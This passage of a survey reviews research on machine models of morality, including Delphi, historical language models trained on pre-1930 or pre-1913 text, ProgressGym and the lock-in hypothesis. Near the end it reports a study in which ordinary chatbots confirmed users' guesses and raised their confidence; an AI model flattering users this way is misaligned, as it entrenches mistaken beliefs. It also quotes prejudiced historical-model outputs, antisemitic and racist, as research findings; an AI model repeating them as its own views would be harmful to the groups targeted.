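This version was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the website, but 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. An engineer can see which judgements led to the answer and change a rule, which provides some of the transparency that Talat and colleagues want. But Delphi's own judgements still come without reasons, and its judgement of the whole query counts three times as much as the result of a rule.

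Other changes address narrower complaints. The first paper claimed that its data represented diverse judgements, but Talat and colleagues found no evidence for this. The journal version states that the workers were mostly educated, white Americans. Talat and colleagues also complained that almost all the authors were computer scientists, and a philosopher, Regina Rini, has since joined them. The journal version concedes that norms differ between societies and change over time, and that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday decisions.

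These changes answer the objection about diversity and much of the objection about averages, since Jiang and colleagues no longer treat the crowd's judgement as sufficient. They do little to secure the right to contestation. Researchers can inspect the code and request the data, but someone who thinks a norm is unjust still has no procedure for getting it reconsidered.

### After Delphi

Delphi's scores are now mainly of historical interest. The newest model in the published comparison, GPT-4, dates from 2023, and we can infer little about current models from its result. General-purpose chatbots have largely replaced purpose-built moral models. People now ask moral questions of the same system they use to write emails, and developers try to shape its answers as part of its general training.

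Talat and colleagues would prefer machines that, like seat belts, are safe without judging anything. That approach suits cars better than chatbots, because if someone asks a chatbot whether to lie to a dying parent, even a refusal to answer can affect what they do.

### Adding a community and a date

Delphi's only input is the text describing the situation. A verdict also depends on the community and the dates, but users cannot set these separately. The workers who supplied the data fixed the community and the date of the judgement, and they were mostly Americans working shortly before the datasets appeared in 2020 and 2021.

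A user can add "in Vietnam" or "in 1890" to a situation, but the judgements behind the answer still come from the same people. At best, the answer is what an American around 2020 would think about Vietnam or 1890. When asked about drinking coffee if you are Mormon, Delphi answered "you shouldn't", which Talat and colleagues presume comes from the Mormon ban on coffee. A worker could have known about that ban without being Mormon or agreeing with it.

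To include the missing items, a builder would have to train a model of *p*(*j* | *s*, *c*, *t*₁, *t*₂), where *c* is the community, *t*₁ the date of the act and *t*₂ the date of the judgement. Jiang and colleagues propose part of this, which is to collect judgements from particular countries or languages and compare what each community shares. The builder could not simply add these labels to the Norm Bank, because its makers had no direct access to the original workers. Each new judgement would need a date and a record of the community whose norms the person judging accepts, which may not be the country they live in.

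The situations would have to change too. An American forum about quarrels will rarely mention which hand to eat with, so translating its questions into Tamil would miss many of the norms that matter to Tamil speakers. People in each community would need to supply their own situations and judge a common set so that the builder could compare communities. Several people should judge each situation, and the builder should keep all their answers, since a majority vote hides disagreement within a community.

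Surveying many communities over time may take a manageable amount of data. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent accuracy on the Norm Bank after training on 0.1 per cent of the examples, or about 1,700. At that number per survey, covering twenty communities in five different years would take 170,000 judgements, a tenth of the Norm Bank. This estimate is probably too low, because T5 had already been trained on a great deal of English text and may have needed few examples to reproduce Americans' judgements.

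Repeated surveys would also cover only the years when someone ran them. A model of judgements from 1890 has to be trained on what people wrote at the time, because its builders cannot recruit people from that year as crowdworkers.

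## Reading past norms from dated texts: the Moral Choice Machine and language models trained on old books

In 2020, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt published the Moral Choice Machine, an early attempt to score the moral views in texts from different periods.

### Scores from sentence vectors

The program uses a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector, or list of several hundred numbers. The encoder gives each word its own vector, adjusts that vector for the surrounding words, and combines the results, so "kill time" and "kill people" get different vectors. In training, it learns to give similar vectors to sentences that tend to occur together, such as a question and its usual answer.

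The similarity of two vectors, *u* and *v*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

It is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. To score an action, the program puts it into a question and compares the question with two opposite answers:

score = cos(question, "yes" answer) − cos(question, "no" answer)

Suppose the question "Should I help people?" has a similarity of 0.62 to "Yes, I should" and 0.55 to "No, I should not". The score is the difference, 0.07, and a positive score counts as approval. The program repeats this with other wordings, such as "Is it okay to help people?", and averages the scores.

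Schramowski and colleagues trained the encoder separately on books and news dated between 1510 and 2009, and on religious texts and national constitutions, which let them compare an action's scores across sources. In news from 1987 and 1996–97, getting married and becoming a good parent scored very highly. In news from 2008–09, their scores were lower but still positive, while the scores for going to work and going to school had risen.

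These changes are hard to interpret. People may have come to value marriage less, or newspapers may have written less about weddings. The last set of articles also comes from a financial crisis, when there was more news about jobs. The score measures which sentences resemble each other, which is a poor guide to approval. For example, harming people scored badly, but the score improved when the researchers described the victims with a string of pleasant adjectives, though most people would not think this made the act any better.

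### Finding the texts behind a change

A falling score does not show which texts pulled it down. Ramezani, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change*, propose a way to find them. Their method follows one person, group or thing through a dated collection. For Bill Clinton in the New York Times, it works like this:

1. Take the sentences that mention Clinton, remove words with no moral content, and average the vectors of the rest.
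2. Compare that average with the vectors of known words for virtue and vice, which gives the probability that an article presents him in a good light.
3. Average the articles for each month, and look for shifts too large to be chance.
4. Sort the articles into topics and recalculate the later average without each topic in turn. The topic whose removal brings the average closest to its old level is the main source of the change.

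Suppose the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.40. If it would have fallen only to 0.57 without the articles about a sex scandal, but to 0.41 without the articles about the budget, the method attributes the fall to the scandal.

Ramezani and colleagues checked part of the method on 21,482 tweets that people had labelled. Its estimates of how favourably tweets on a topic treated a given name correlated with the labels at 0.81, or 0.64 without information about topics. The method was much worse at estimating how often the tweets were about morality, where the correlation was 0.31.

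The method tracks changes in how writers judge a person, but those judgments can change while norms stay the same. Clinton's reputation could have fallen in early 1998 because people learned something new about him and judged it by the same standards as before. To find a change in norms, a researcher would have to track judgments of an act, such as adultery, instead of a person.

### Models trained only on old text

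Both methods return numbers, whereas a historical language model generates text, so a user can ask it a new question and ask for a reason. The simplest way to approximate such a model is to tell a modern chatbot to answer as if it were 1930, but such instructions do not reliably suppress its information about later events. Some builders have therefore trained models from scratch only on old text. The historical models built for ProgressGym, a benchmark of moral change, are a compromise, made by training a modern model further on old texts.

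One of the largest models trained from scratch on old texts is talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in 2026. It has 13 billion adjustable numbers and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930. The texts include books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, *Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Nearly all were originally printed, so software had to convert scans of the pages into text. Talkie's builders used older character-recognition programs because newer ones based on language models sometimes insert modern facts.

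TypewriterLM stops earlier. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained it on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913, almost 98 per cent of them from books in Harvard's libraries. It has 7.24 billion adjustable numbers. To keep later material out, they took precautions at several stages:

- They deleted library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits, which modern institutions had added to old books.
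- They built the model's vocabulary from the old texts alone.
- They taught it to answer questions with responses drawn from passages written before 1913. A response could use only words from its passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

The last precaution is unusual, because builders often teach a model to converse by showing it answers from a modern chatbot, which can also teach it modern attitudes. Luo and colleagues used a modern chatbot, Claude, to write the first thousand questions, but people checked these for knowledge from later periods.

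### How the present leaks in

To test whether a model respects its cutoff, Luo and colleagues measured how much 2,344 historical events from Wikipedia surprised it. If a model gives a description of an event the probability *p*, its surprise is:

surprise = −log₂ *p* / length of the description in bytes

Dividing by length makes long and short descriptions comparable. Surprise rises around the cutoff for TypewriterLM and talkie and stays higher afterwards, while for a modern model it stays about level.

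Luo and colleagues then asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. The version of talkie trained for conversation gave the right year and correct details for 34.5 per cent of the events before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2 per cent. Both models showed some knowledge of fewer than 1 per cent of later events. But TypewriterLM answered correctly about so few earlier events that its low rate of leaks is only moderately reassuring.

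Some leaks are easy to spot. Talkie can name the American president of 1936, and TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both of TypewriterLM's facts to journals and other series that a library had catalogued under the year of their first volume, which let volumes from after 1913 pass the filter.

A leaked moral attitude is much harder to detect than a leaked fact. A model with a 1913 cutoff should not be able to describe the Civil Rights Act, but if it produces a statement that races deserve equal treatment, the source could be either a modern text or Frederick Douglass. Luo and colleagues warn that their tests may miss later social values.

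### Guessing what a 1930 model will condemn

Many people believe that morals have declined, although repeated surveys give little support for this. Yakura and colleagues used talkie to study whether contact with a model trained on old texts would weaken that belief.

They recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. Participants talked briefly with their model, then guessed how it would complete unfinished sentences about moral questions, such as whether a wife should take paid work if her husband earns enough for them both. For each sentence, they chose good, bad or neither and supplied the reason. Each participant got four of the study's twelve questions and up to three attempts at each. After every attempt, another language model scored the guess from 0 to 5, with full marks for the right verdict and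 essentially the right reason.

The twelve questions covered:

- married women's paid work, and women in high political office
- contraception and abortion
- sex before marriage, same-sex relations, and the employment of an openly gay teacher
- marriage between people of different races
- capital punishment, euthanasia, and hitting children who misbehave
- police permits for buying a gun

Eight items came from old Gallup polls and four from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Yakura and colleagues reworded them so that a reader in 1930 could understand them and the wording did not suggest a verdict. This took some trial and error. For example, they added "deliberately" to "for a woman to end a pregnancy" because Talkie first interpreted the phrase as giving birth.

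The researchers collected the models' answers in advance, sampling each model 25 times per question and usually choosing an answer from the side that came up most often. Talkie's chosen answers described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage", and both the death penalty for murder and hitting a misbehaving child as "justifiable", though its sampled answers on hitting children were split. GPT-5.5's answers often took no side, so the researchers restricted it to two options. The two models' chosen answers disagreed on ten of the twelve questions.

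Before and after the session, participants rated how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued "being kind, honest, nice, and good", on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated how well people lived up to their values. Subtracting the rating of the past from the rating of today gives a gap, which is negative if the participant thinks morals have declined:

| Measure | Talkie: before | Talkie: after | GPT-5.5: before | GPT-5.5: after |
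|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of people 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| Values of people 20 years ago | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.65 | 5.45 |
| Gap in values over 100 years | −0.80 | 0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |
| Gap in behaviour over 100 years | −1.05 | −0.23 | −0.86 | −0.65 |
| Share who think people value being good less than 100 years ago | 61.2% | 40.5% | 53.8% | 50.4% |

Participants in the talkie group no longer believed, on average, that values had declined over the century. The gap between their ratings of past and present people changed by 0.79 points more than in the GPT-5.5 group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). Ratings of people today hardly changed, so the shift came from participants thinking less of the past.

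Talkie's group was also more likely to report that the session had changed how they saw the past and present, but there was little sign that it made them reconsider their own values. One participant wrote, "It made me wonder what we believe now that future generations will find shocking."

Participants averaged 4.27 out of 5 for their best guesses about talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5. People who guessed well did not change their minds more than people who guessed badly. Yakura and colleagues think encountering unfamiliar views may have mattered more than learning to predict them.

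### What the experiment measured

The comparison cannot show that the 1930 cutoff caused the effect, because talkie is also a smaller model with a different style, and its users knew it was a historical model. Yakura and colleagues suggest comparing talkie with a model that its builders trained on modern web pages, using the same design and training budget. They also measured the effect only minutes after the session, so it may not last.

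The questions may also have influenced the result. Participants rated kindness and honesty, but the sentences were mostly about sex, race, gender and punishment, and in conversation people often asked talkie about the rights of women and minorities. Someone who reads an argument against interracial marriage may conclude that people in 1930 were unkind, although many people who held that view then would have considered themselves kind. The participants were judging the norms of 1930 by those of 2026, which is reasonable, but their ratings do not show how much people in 1930 cared about kindness. Questions about keeping promises or visiting sick neighbours might have produced a smaller effect, or none.

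The experiment also provides little evidence that talkie's verdicts match past opinion. Yakura and colleagues compared the verdicts with the oldest available results for the eight Gallup questions and found that five agreed. Random guessing would match at least five about 36 per cent of the time. The polls date from the mid-1930s to 1969, so a mismatch could mean that opinion had changed or that talkie was wrong.

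The paper is also inconsistent about which version of talkie it used, describing the model in one place as trained to follow instructions and in another as without this training. This matters because talkie's builders used feedback from modern AI in that training, which may have softened or modernised the model's verdicts.

### How well the models represent a period

*Chronologic*, by Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), is a broader test. It has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. Most questions specify a writer or a type of publication, because people in 1876 disagreed with each other as much as people do now. One question is how an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 would have described the British official Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. The historian's own book stresses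 that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. A wrong answer comes from a British government report of 1882, which credits Macaulay.

In the first of two tests, Underwood and colleagues measured whether a model gives the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Talkie did best of the seven models they tested this way. When the authentic answer was a passage in a particular writer's voice, talkie ranked it first 24.9 per cent of the time, compared with 13.6 per cent for a model of the same design trained on web pages. This is good evidence that old text helps, though talkie still ranked a wrong answer first about three times out of four.

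In the second test, the models wrote their own answers and a language model compared these with authentic and imitation passages. Here the modern commercial models were far ahead:

| Model | Filling gaps in a text | Writing in a period voice | Knowledge and inference | Average dating error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, trained to converse | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 too late |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 too late |
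| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 too late |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 too late |

Authentic passages average 90 on the scale for writing in a period voice. Underwood and colleagues estimate that a 10-point lead makes a human reader 5 percentage points more likely than chance to prefer the higher-scoring model's answer. At that rate, readers would choose GPT-5.6 over talkie about 69 per cent of the time.

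The language models that write best are not necessarily the most reliable sources on past norms. Underwood and colleagues found that the strongest models exaggerate differences from present-day norms, for example by making women in nineteenth-century novels too pious. A reader who relied on such a model would overestimate how much morals have changed.

Talkie's probabilities could be more useful than the text it generates. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking sentences of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how probable each one is in different years, countries and types of writing. A rule that is likely in sermons but unlikely in novels may have been one that people praised but ignored. They do not think any model they tested is accurate enough for this yet.

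### A faithful model repeats the prejudice

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes three small language models trained on about 3.1 billion words of Polish text from 1800 to 1918, mostly from newspapers and other periodicals. The largest model has 349 million parameters, and training all three cost about $104.

Kocur removed documents containing words that suggested a later date, such as "gestapo", but had to check the list by hand because some words, such as the surname "Stalin", also appeared in the press of 1914. The filtering seems to have worked well. Kocur asked the largest model when the Berlin Wall fell, and it answered 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

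The models reproduce the period's prejudice just as faithfully. Kocur gave them the opening "The Jewish question in Galicia", which was then a province of Austria-Hungary. The middle-sized model continued with a stock figure of the period's antisemitism, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest wrote what looked like a sober population report, in which Galicia had 700,000 foreign Jews and, a few lines later, had once had 82,000 Jews in total. The Austrian census of 1910 counted about 870,000. A reader might find the second answer more convincing because it has many numbers and no insults.

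These are single samples, and the opening phrase prompts hostile text. To test the largest model without such a prompt, Kocur gave it 2,577 openings that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. It mentioned one in 320 of its continuations, about 12 per cent. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. With so few read, the true share among the 320 could be anywhere from about 3 to 24 per cent.

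Language models could have assessed more of the continuations, but their judgements of what counts as prejudice differed. Kocur gave five modern models the same 301 continuations and the same written definition of prejudice. The share they classified as prejudiced ranged from 6.3 to 39.9 per cent. If a researcher used one of these models to measure prejudice by decade, the result would depend heavily on which model they chose.

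Kocur argues that removing the antisemitism would make the models less useful to historians, since its presence is evidence that the models learned what their sources contain. But Kocur advises against offering them to the public without a filter and a visible explanation. This advice seems right, because a historian who enters that phrase expects period attitudes, while a pupil who asks about Galicia might take the invented figures for facts.

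### From print to norms

At best, a historical model reproduces what people printed, which can differ from what they thought. Nobody needs to write a pamphlet in favour of a norm that everyone accepts, so printed texts tend to focus on disputed norms. If a town's sermons condemn dancing every year, some people there clearly disapproved, but others must have kept dancing. A model trained on the sermons will learn the condemnation but not how many people agreed with it.

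The people who wrote these texts were also a narrow group. Underwood and colleagues note that published writing over-represents the experience of elites, and libraries narrow the selection further. Nearly four fifths of Kocur's text comes from the digital library of one university in Kraków. Most Jews in Galicia spoke Yiddish, so a collection of Polish newspapers contains few of their replies to the many descriptions of them. A model with a 1913 cutoff has the same gap on child labour. TypewriterLM's sources include British parliamentary debates, which record what politicians said about factories, but the children who worked in those factories published almost nothing.

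A model's cutoff date also marks only the end of the period its training text covers. Most of TypewriterLM's text comes from the nineteenth century, so a verdict from the "1913" model may be closer to the opinion of 1860. A user who wants to know how people judged a mill owner in 1890 gets an answer based on text from before and after that year, with no indication of how much came from each period.

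A view that appears often in print may not be one that the people writing about it held. Abolitionists quoted slaveholders' arguments to refute them, and a model that learns to continue such passages learns both sides. Using the model's output as moral advice would be a further mistake, because describing a norm does not amount to recommending it.

Historians can still use historical models to decide where to look. If talkie's answers regularly treat paid work as wrong for married women but acceptable for widows, a historian can check whether letters, wage records and court cases show the same distinction. As a stricter test, Yakura and colleagues propose training a model on one person's writings up to a certain year and checking whether it predicts what that person wrote later. They also propose a series of models with cutoffs from 1900 to 2000. If the answer to a moral question changed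 between the 1920 and 1930 models, and the mix of newspapers, books and authors had stayed the same, the change would be evidence that printed norms had shifted in that decade.

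## Learning from nine centuries of moral change: ProgressGym

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) arranged historical language models in a series, one for each century, so that a system could learn how moral views change, an aim they call "progress alignment". Ordinary alignment methods train a chatbot on the preferences of people alive today, so it learns their moral mistakes too. If millions of people then take its advice, it may entrench those mistakes, a danger known as value lock-in.

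Qiu and colleagues argue that societies have corrected moral mistakes, for example by abolishing slavery, and that a system could learn to imitate how they did it. Their proposal is one response to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's question of how a machine built in ancient Greece could come to reject slavery.

### Nine centuries of mostly English text

ProgressGym uses 38 gigabytes of text dated between 1221 and 2022. Qiu and colleagues removed garbled passages and had a small language model, Mistral-7B, correct scanning errors and translate old or foreign text into modern English. They then trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 further on the text of each of the nine centuries separately, producing 18 historical models.

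Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, and training on historical texts didn't fully displace what it had learned. When a user asked the 13th-century model about the relation between God and the king, it replied that "in many monarchies" people consider the king God's appointee. A subject of Henry III probably wouldn't have answered in the detached style of an encyclopedia. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models are limited in how well they reflect historical values, and they later trained a second set.

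Qiu and colleagues also measured trends in the texts directly. GPT-4 scored a sample of passages for five themes, and a statistical program extended the scores to the rest. Scores for religion peaked in the 16th century and fell sharply after the 17th, which they link to the Reformation and the Enlightenment.

The sources also changed at about that time. One of the four collections, Early English Books Online, covers books printed up to 1700 and contains many sermons and devotional works. Another, the Pile of Law, is mostly modern American legal documents and supplies roughly two thirds of all the text. Court rulings mention God less often than sermons do, so religion would seem to decline even if belief had stayed the same. Qiu and colleagues warn that these changes in sources may bias their results.

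### A model's values as 19 numbers

To compare models, Qiu and colleagues give each one a questionnaire and reduce its answers to 19 numbers. They started with 1,868 questions from three existing sets and expanded them to 5,104 by rewording questions and generating new ones. The numbers fall into four groups:

- Basic morality and social morality, the first two groups, both cover how the model chooses between moral rules in a dilemma. One question, about the rule against deceiving people, asks what a student who missed a graded assignment should do: accept the situation, or invent a family tragedy.
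- Values cover how much weight the model gives to certain considerations, such as loyalty to a group, when it chooses.
- Views cover the model's general picture of the world. For example, the model may interpret a discovery about the origin of the universe as evidence of God's purpose or of a mechanical universe driven by chance.

For each question, the program calculates how likely the model is to choose a given answer, averages this over several wordings, and adds the result to the relevant numbers in the model's list. It then compares two models by the cosine similarity of their lists, which the Moral Choice Machine also used to compare sentences.

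The questions are meant to make sense in any century, but one involves a graded assignment, which would have been unfamiliar to a medieval student. Models from distant centuries generally differed more in their views of the world than models from neighbouring ones. All nine were very similar on some basic moral concerns. Qiu and colleagues think this may be because basic morality has changed little. It may also be because all the models started as Llama 3.

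### Following, predicting and influencing

ProgressGym sets three tasks. In each, the historical models represent the people of their centuries, and the system being tested moves forward one century at a time.

**PG-Follow** tests whether a system can keep up with moral change. For each century, that century's model answers questions, the system trains on the answers, and the system is scored on its similarity to the model. The maximum score over the whole run is 8.

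**PG-Predict** rewards similarity to later centuries. For each century, it adds the system's highest similarity to that century or any later one. If there were only three centuries, a system with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, from earliest to latest, would score 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4. If the similarities were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the score would be 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. The maximum on the full task is 45.

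**PG-Coevolve** adds the system's influence on people. At each step, the system learns from human answers. A simulated population then trains on answers from the next century's model, which represent ordinary historical change, and on the system's answers, which represent its influence. The score, again out of 45, depends on how closely the population resembles later centuries. In the published pseudocode, the system seems to learn from the original historical model, not from the population it has influenced. If the released program does the same, the task omits half of the feedback loop it is supposed to test.

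### Two families of methods

Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of method, both built on standard ways of training a chatbot from people's choices between pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate model.

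A **lifelong** method repeats this training with each new century's preferences. The iterative version continues from the system produced for the previous century, and the independent version starts again from the original system.

An **extrapolative** method trains the system on preferences that it predicts for a later century. It records each past choice as +1 or −1, fits a curve through the most recent values, and extends the curve. The builder chooses how many centuries ahead to predict, *K*, and the order of the curve, *M*. Qiu and colleagues tested *M* = *K* = 1 and *M* = *K* = 2. According to the theorem in their appendix, the curve is the polynomial of degree *M* through the last *M* + 1 values. If *ωₙ* is the current century's answer, the predictions are:

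first-order: *ωₙ₊₁* = 2*ωₙ* − *ωₙ₋₁*

second-order: *ωₙ₊₂* = 6*ωₙ* − 8*ωₙ₋₁* + 3*ωₙ₋₂*

The sign of the result gives the predicted answer, and its size determines how many copies of that answer, up to five, go into the training data.

Suppose the question is whether owning slaves is acceptable, with +1 for yes and −1 for no:

| Answers in the last three centuries | Lifelong | First-order | Second-order |
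|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no | −1 | −3 | −11 |
| Yes, no, no | −1 | −1 | +5 |
| No, no, no | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first row, opinion has just turned against slavery, and both extrapolative methods exaggerate the change. The limit of five copies reduces the −11 to −5. In the second row, opinion has opposed slavery for two centuries, but the second-order method predicts strong approval two centuries later. A parabola through +1, −1 and −1 reaches its lowest point between the last two values and then rises, so the method treats a settled norm as one about to reverse. The limit on copies does not correct this because the prediction has the wrong sign.

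This reversal depends on which of the paper's two definitions the program follows. The main text requires the *M*-th difference between successive answers to be zero:

∇ᴹ*ω* = 0

With *M* = 2, this produces a straight line, and the prediction in the second row stays at −1. But Qiu and colleagues also treat the lifelong method as extrapolation of order zero, which fits the theorem better.

### The results

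Higher scores are better:

| Method | Version | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | Iterative | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 |
| Lifelong | Independent | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.84 | 31.34 |
| First-order | Iterative | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.09 | 31.33 |
| First-order | Independent | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.16 | 31.00 |
| Second-order | Iterative | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.07 | 30.07 |
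| Second-order | Independent | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.49 | 29.81 |

A lifelong method, which makes no predictions, scored highest on the prediction task. With DPO, extrapolation lowered the score on both tasks, and second-order extrapolation lowered it more than first-order did.

With RLHF, the independent second-order method did best on both tasks. However, repeated training can damage a model so badly that it no longer follows instructions, and a round without usable answers scores zero. The low RLHF scores may therefore reflect broken models more than poor predictions.

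On PG-Coevolve with DPO, the second-order method scored 38.96, the lifelong method 36.65 and the first-order method 36.54. With RLHF, the lifelong method scored 38.65, but both extrapolative methods broke the model and couldn't finish.

Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They tested only the smaller models and reported a single score for each combination with no margin of error, so nobody can tell whether a gap such as 31.68 versus 31.33 is real. They also didn't include a system that never updates, which might have scored well too because the century models are so similar on some measures.

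DPO beat RLHF in 13 of 15 comparisons, perhaps because DPO doesn't use a separate preference model, which could introduce bias. This is probably the clearest pattern in the results, but it concerns training methods rather than moral change.

### Later norms are not always better

Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as "strictly value-neutral" because it does not assume in advance which direction progress takes. They present this partly as a safeguard against misuse. But in PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve, they reward similarity to later centuries and call the result a "measure of progress", which assumes that later values are better.

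The transatlantic slave trade is a clear counterexample. It grew enormously between the 16th and 18th centuries, so a system that extrapolated in 1750 from practice, or from the writings of people who defended the trade, would have predicted more slavery. To recognise abolition as progress and the growth of the trade as decline, a system needs a moral standard that doesn't come from the trend itself.

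ProgressGym cites studies that found values moving in a positive direction. One is the Moral Choice Machine, whose scores are weak evidence of what people approved of. Even a reliable trend would show only that values had moved towards those of the people who decided which direction counted as positive.

The evidence also comes from a narrow tradition. More than 99.9 per cent of the documents are in English, and Qiu and colleagues accept that the collection does not represent most human cultures. They plan to add texts from other cultures, but say that mixing them creates statistical difficulties. If the share of Indian texts rose from one century to the next, for example, the program might treat a difference between England and India as a change over time.

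Nine centuries are also very few data points, and the second-order method uses only the latest three. Qiu and colleagues point out that there is only one human history to learn from, so more ambitious methods would need artificial data. Dividing history into centuries also hides rapid change within each century. The 20th-century model was trained both on texts written when many countries punished homosexuality and on texts written when several had begun to recognise same-sex couples.

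Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation can strengthen or weaken ideas already in the data but cannot produce new ones, and they think new concepts have been a major force in moral progress. A 13th-century questionnaire, for example, would not have included a question about a patient's informed consent to research. The researchers suggest that language models could help with moral philosophy, where people might develop such concepts by reasoning. They add that technical methods need support from governance.

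Despite these problems, PG-Follow is useful even without a theory of progress. If a chatbot still reflects the norms of its release date ten years later, it will mislead people about what others now think, whether or not norms have improved since.

### The lock-in hypothesis

ProgressGym assumes that chatbots could freeze their users' values. Qiu and a partly different group of colleagues tested this the following year in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025). They propose that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added confidence, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from the same people.

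Their mathematical model has one chatbot and *N* − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same quantity, such as how harmful a pesticide is. Each user keeps making independent, slightly inaccurate measurements. The chatbot combines everyone's estimates and announces the result, which users combine with their own measurements. The result already includes what users told the chatbot, but they treat it as new evidence and so count their own evidence twice.

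Let *λ*₁ be the chatbot's trust in each user and *λ*₂ each user's trust in the chatbot. A trust of 0.1 means treating the other party's estimate as only a tenth as precise as it claims to be. The group is certain to miss the truth if:

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which old evidence is multiplied on each trip from the users to the chatbot and back. At 0.9, old evidence fades and new measurements correct early errors. At 1.1, it grows by 10 per cent each trip and is almost seven times as strong after 20 trips, so chance errors in the first measurements eventually outweigh everything learned later. With 100 users, any trust above 0.1 in both directions is enough to push the factor above 1.

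The result depends heavily on how trust changes as the group grows. With a million users and the same levels of trust, lock-in would be inevitable, but the chatbot would probably give each user far less weight. Qiu and colleagues note that people also discount large groups, and may care less about a poll of five million strangers than about a talk with five friends. Their model leaves out sources of knowledge that don't depend on the chatbot, as well as conversations between users. It also requires a true answer that people can measure, which may not exist for a norm about how long a widow should mourn.

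### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues next simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. They gave each simulated person an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring earlier. In each round, another copy of the model summarised everyone's opinions, and the simulated people consulted it as an expert and updated their own. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics tested.

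This simulation is weak evidence about real people. The same language model played every person and the expert, so some of the convergence may come from the model's own tendencies. The researchers had also told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, and nobody received new evidence from outside. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include such evidence.

They also analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They excluded conversations that looked automated, extracted the concepts mentioned, and arranged these in a tree with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main test used the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. They measured diversity as:

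*D* = 1 − log(average of *T* / *T*ᵤᵥ) / log *T*

Here *T* is the size of the whole tree, and *T*ᵤᵥ is the size of the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts, *u* and *v*. If the tree has a million concepts and two of them typically share a branch of a thousand, *D* is 0.5. *D* is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

The first hypothesis was that diversity would fall over time. It fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both changes were statistically significant. The second was that the trend would turn downward whenever the website switched to a new version of a model, because the new version had learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, this happened at all three switches that the researchers could test, though other measures gave unclear results for the last GPT-3.5 update.

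A further analysis followed the most active 1 per cent of users and accounted for differences between them. All six measures suggested that updates reduced diversity, but the effect was statistically significant on only two, and not on the main measure (*p* = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why diversity fell after the updates. A new version of the chatbot may be better at some tasks, which would change what people use it for even if it had learned nothing from its users. The measure also records the concepts people discuss rather than their beliefs. A user who argues for abortion rights and one who argues against them mention much the same concepts, and a user can change sides without changing *D*. To separate these explanations, they propose randomised experiments, run either by AI companies or with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's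 answers.

### Experiments on people

Later experiments have tested parts of this process. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers, which was that the numbers were even. Of the participants who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5 per cent discovered it, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot. The ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one told to confirm users' guesses, and it made users more confident. This supports the idea that a chatbot can entrench a belief, but the belief was about numbers, and the experiment did not feed users' beliefs back into later training.

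In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied values directly by asking 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think without recommending a decision.

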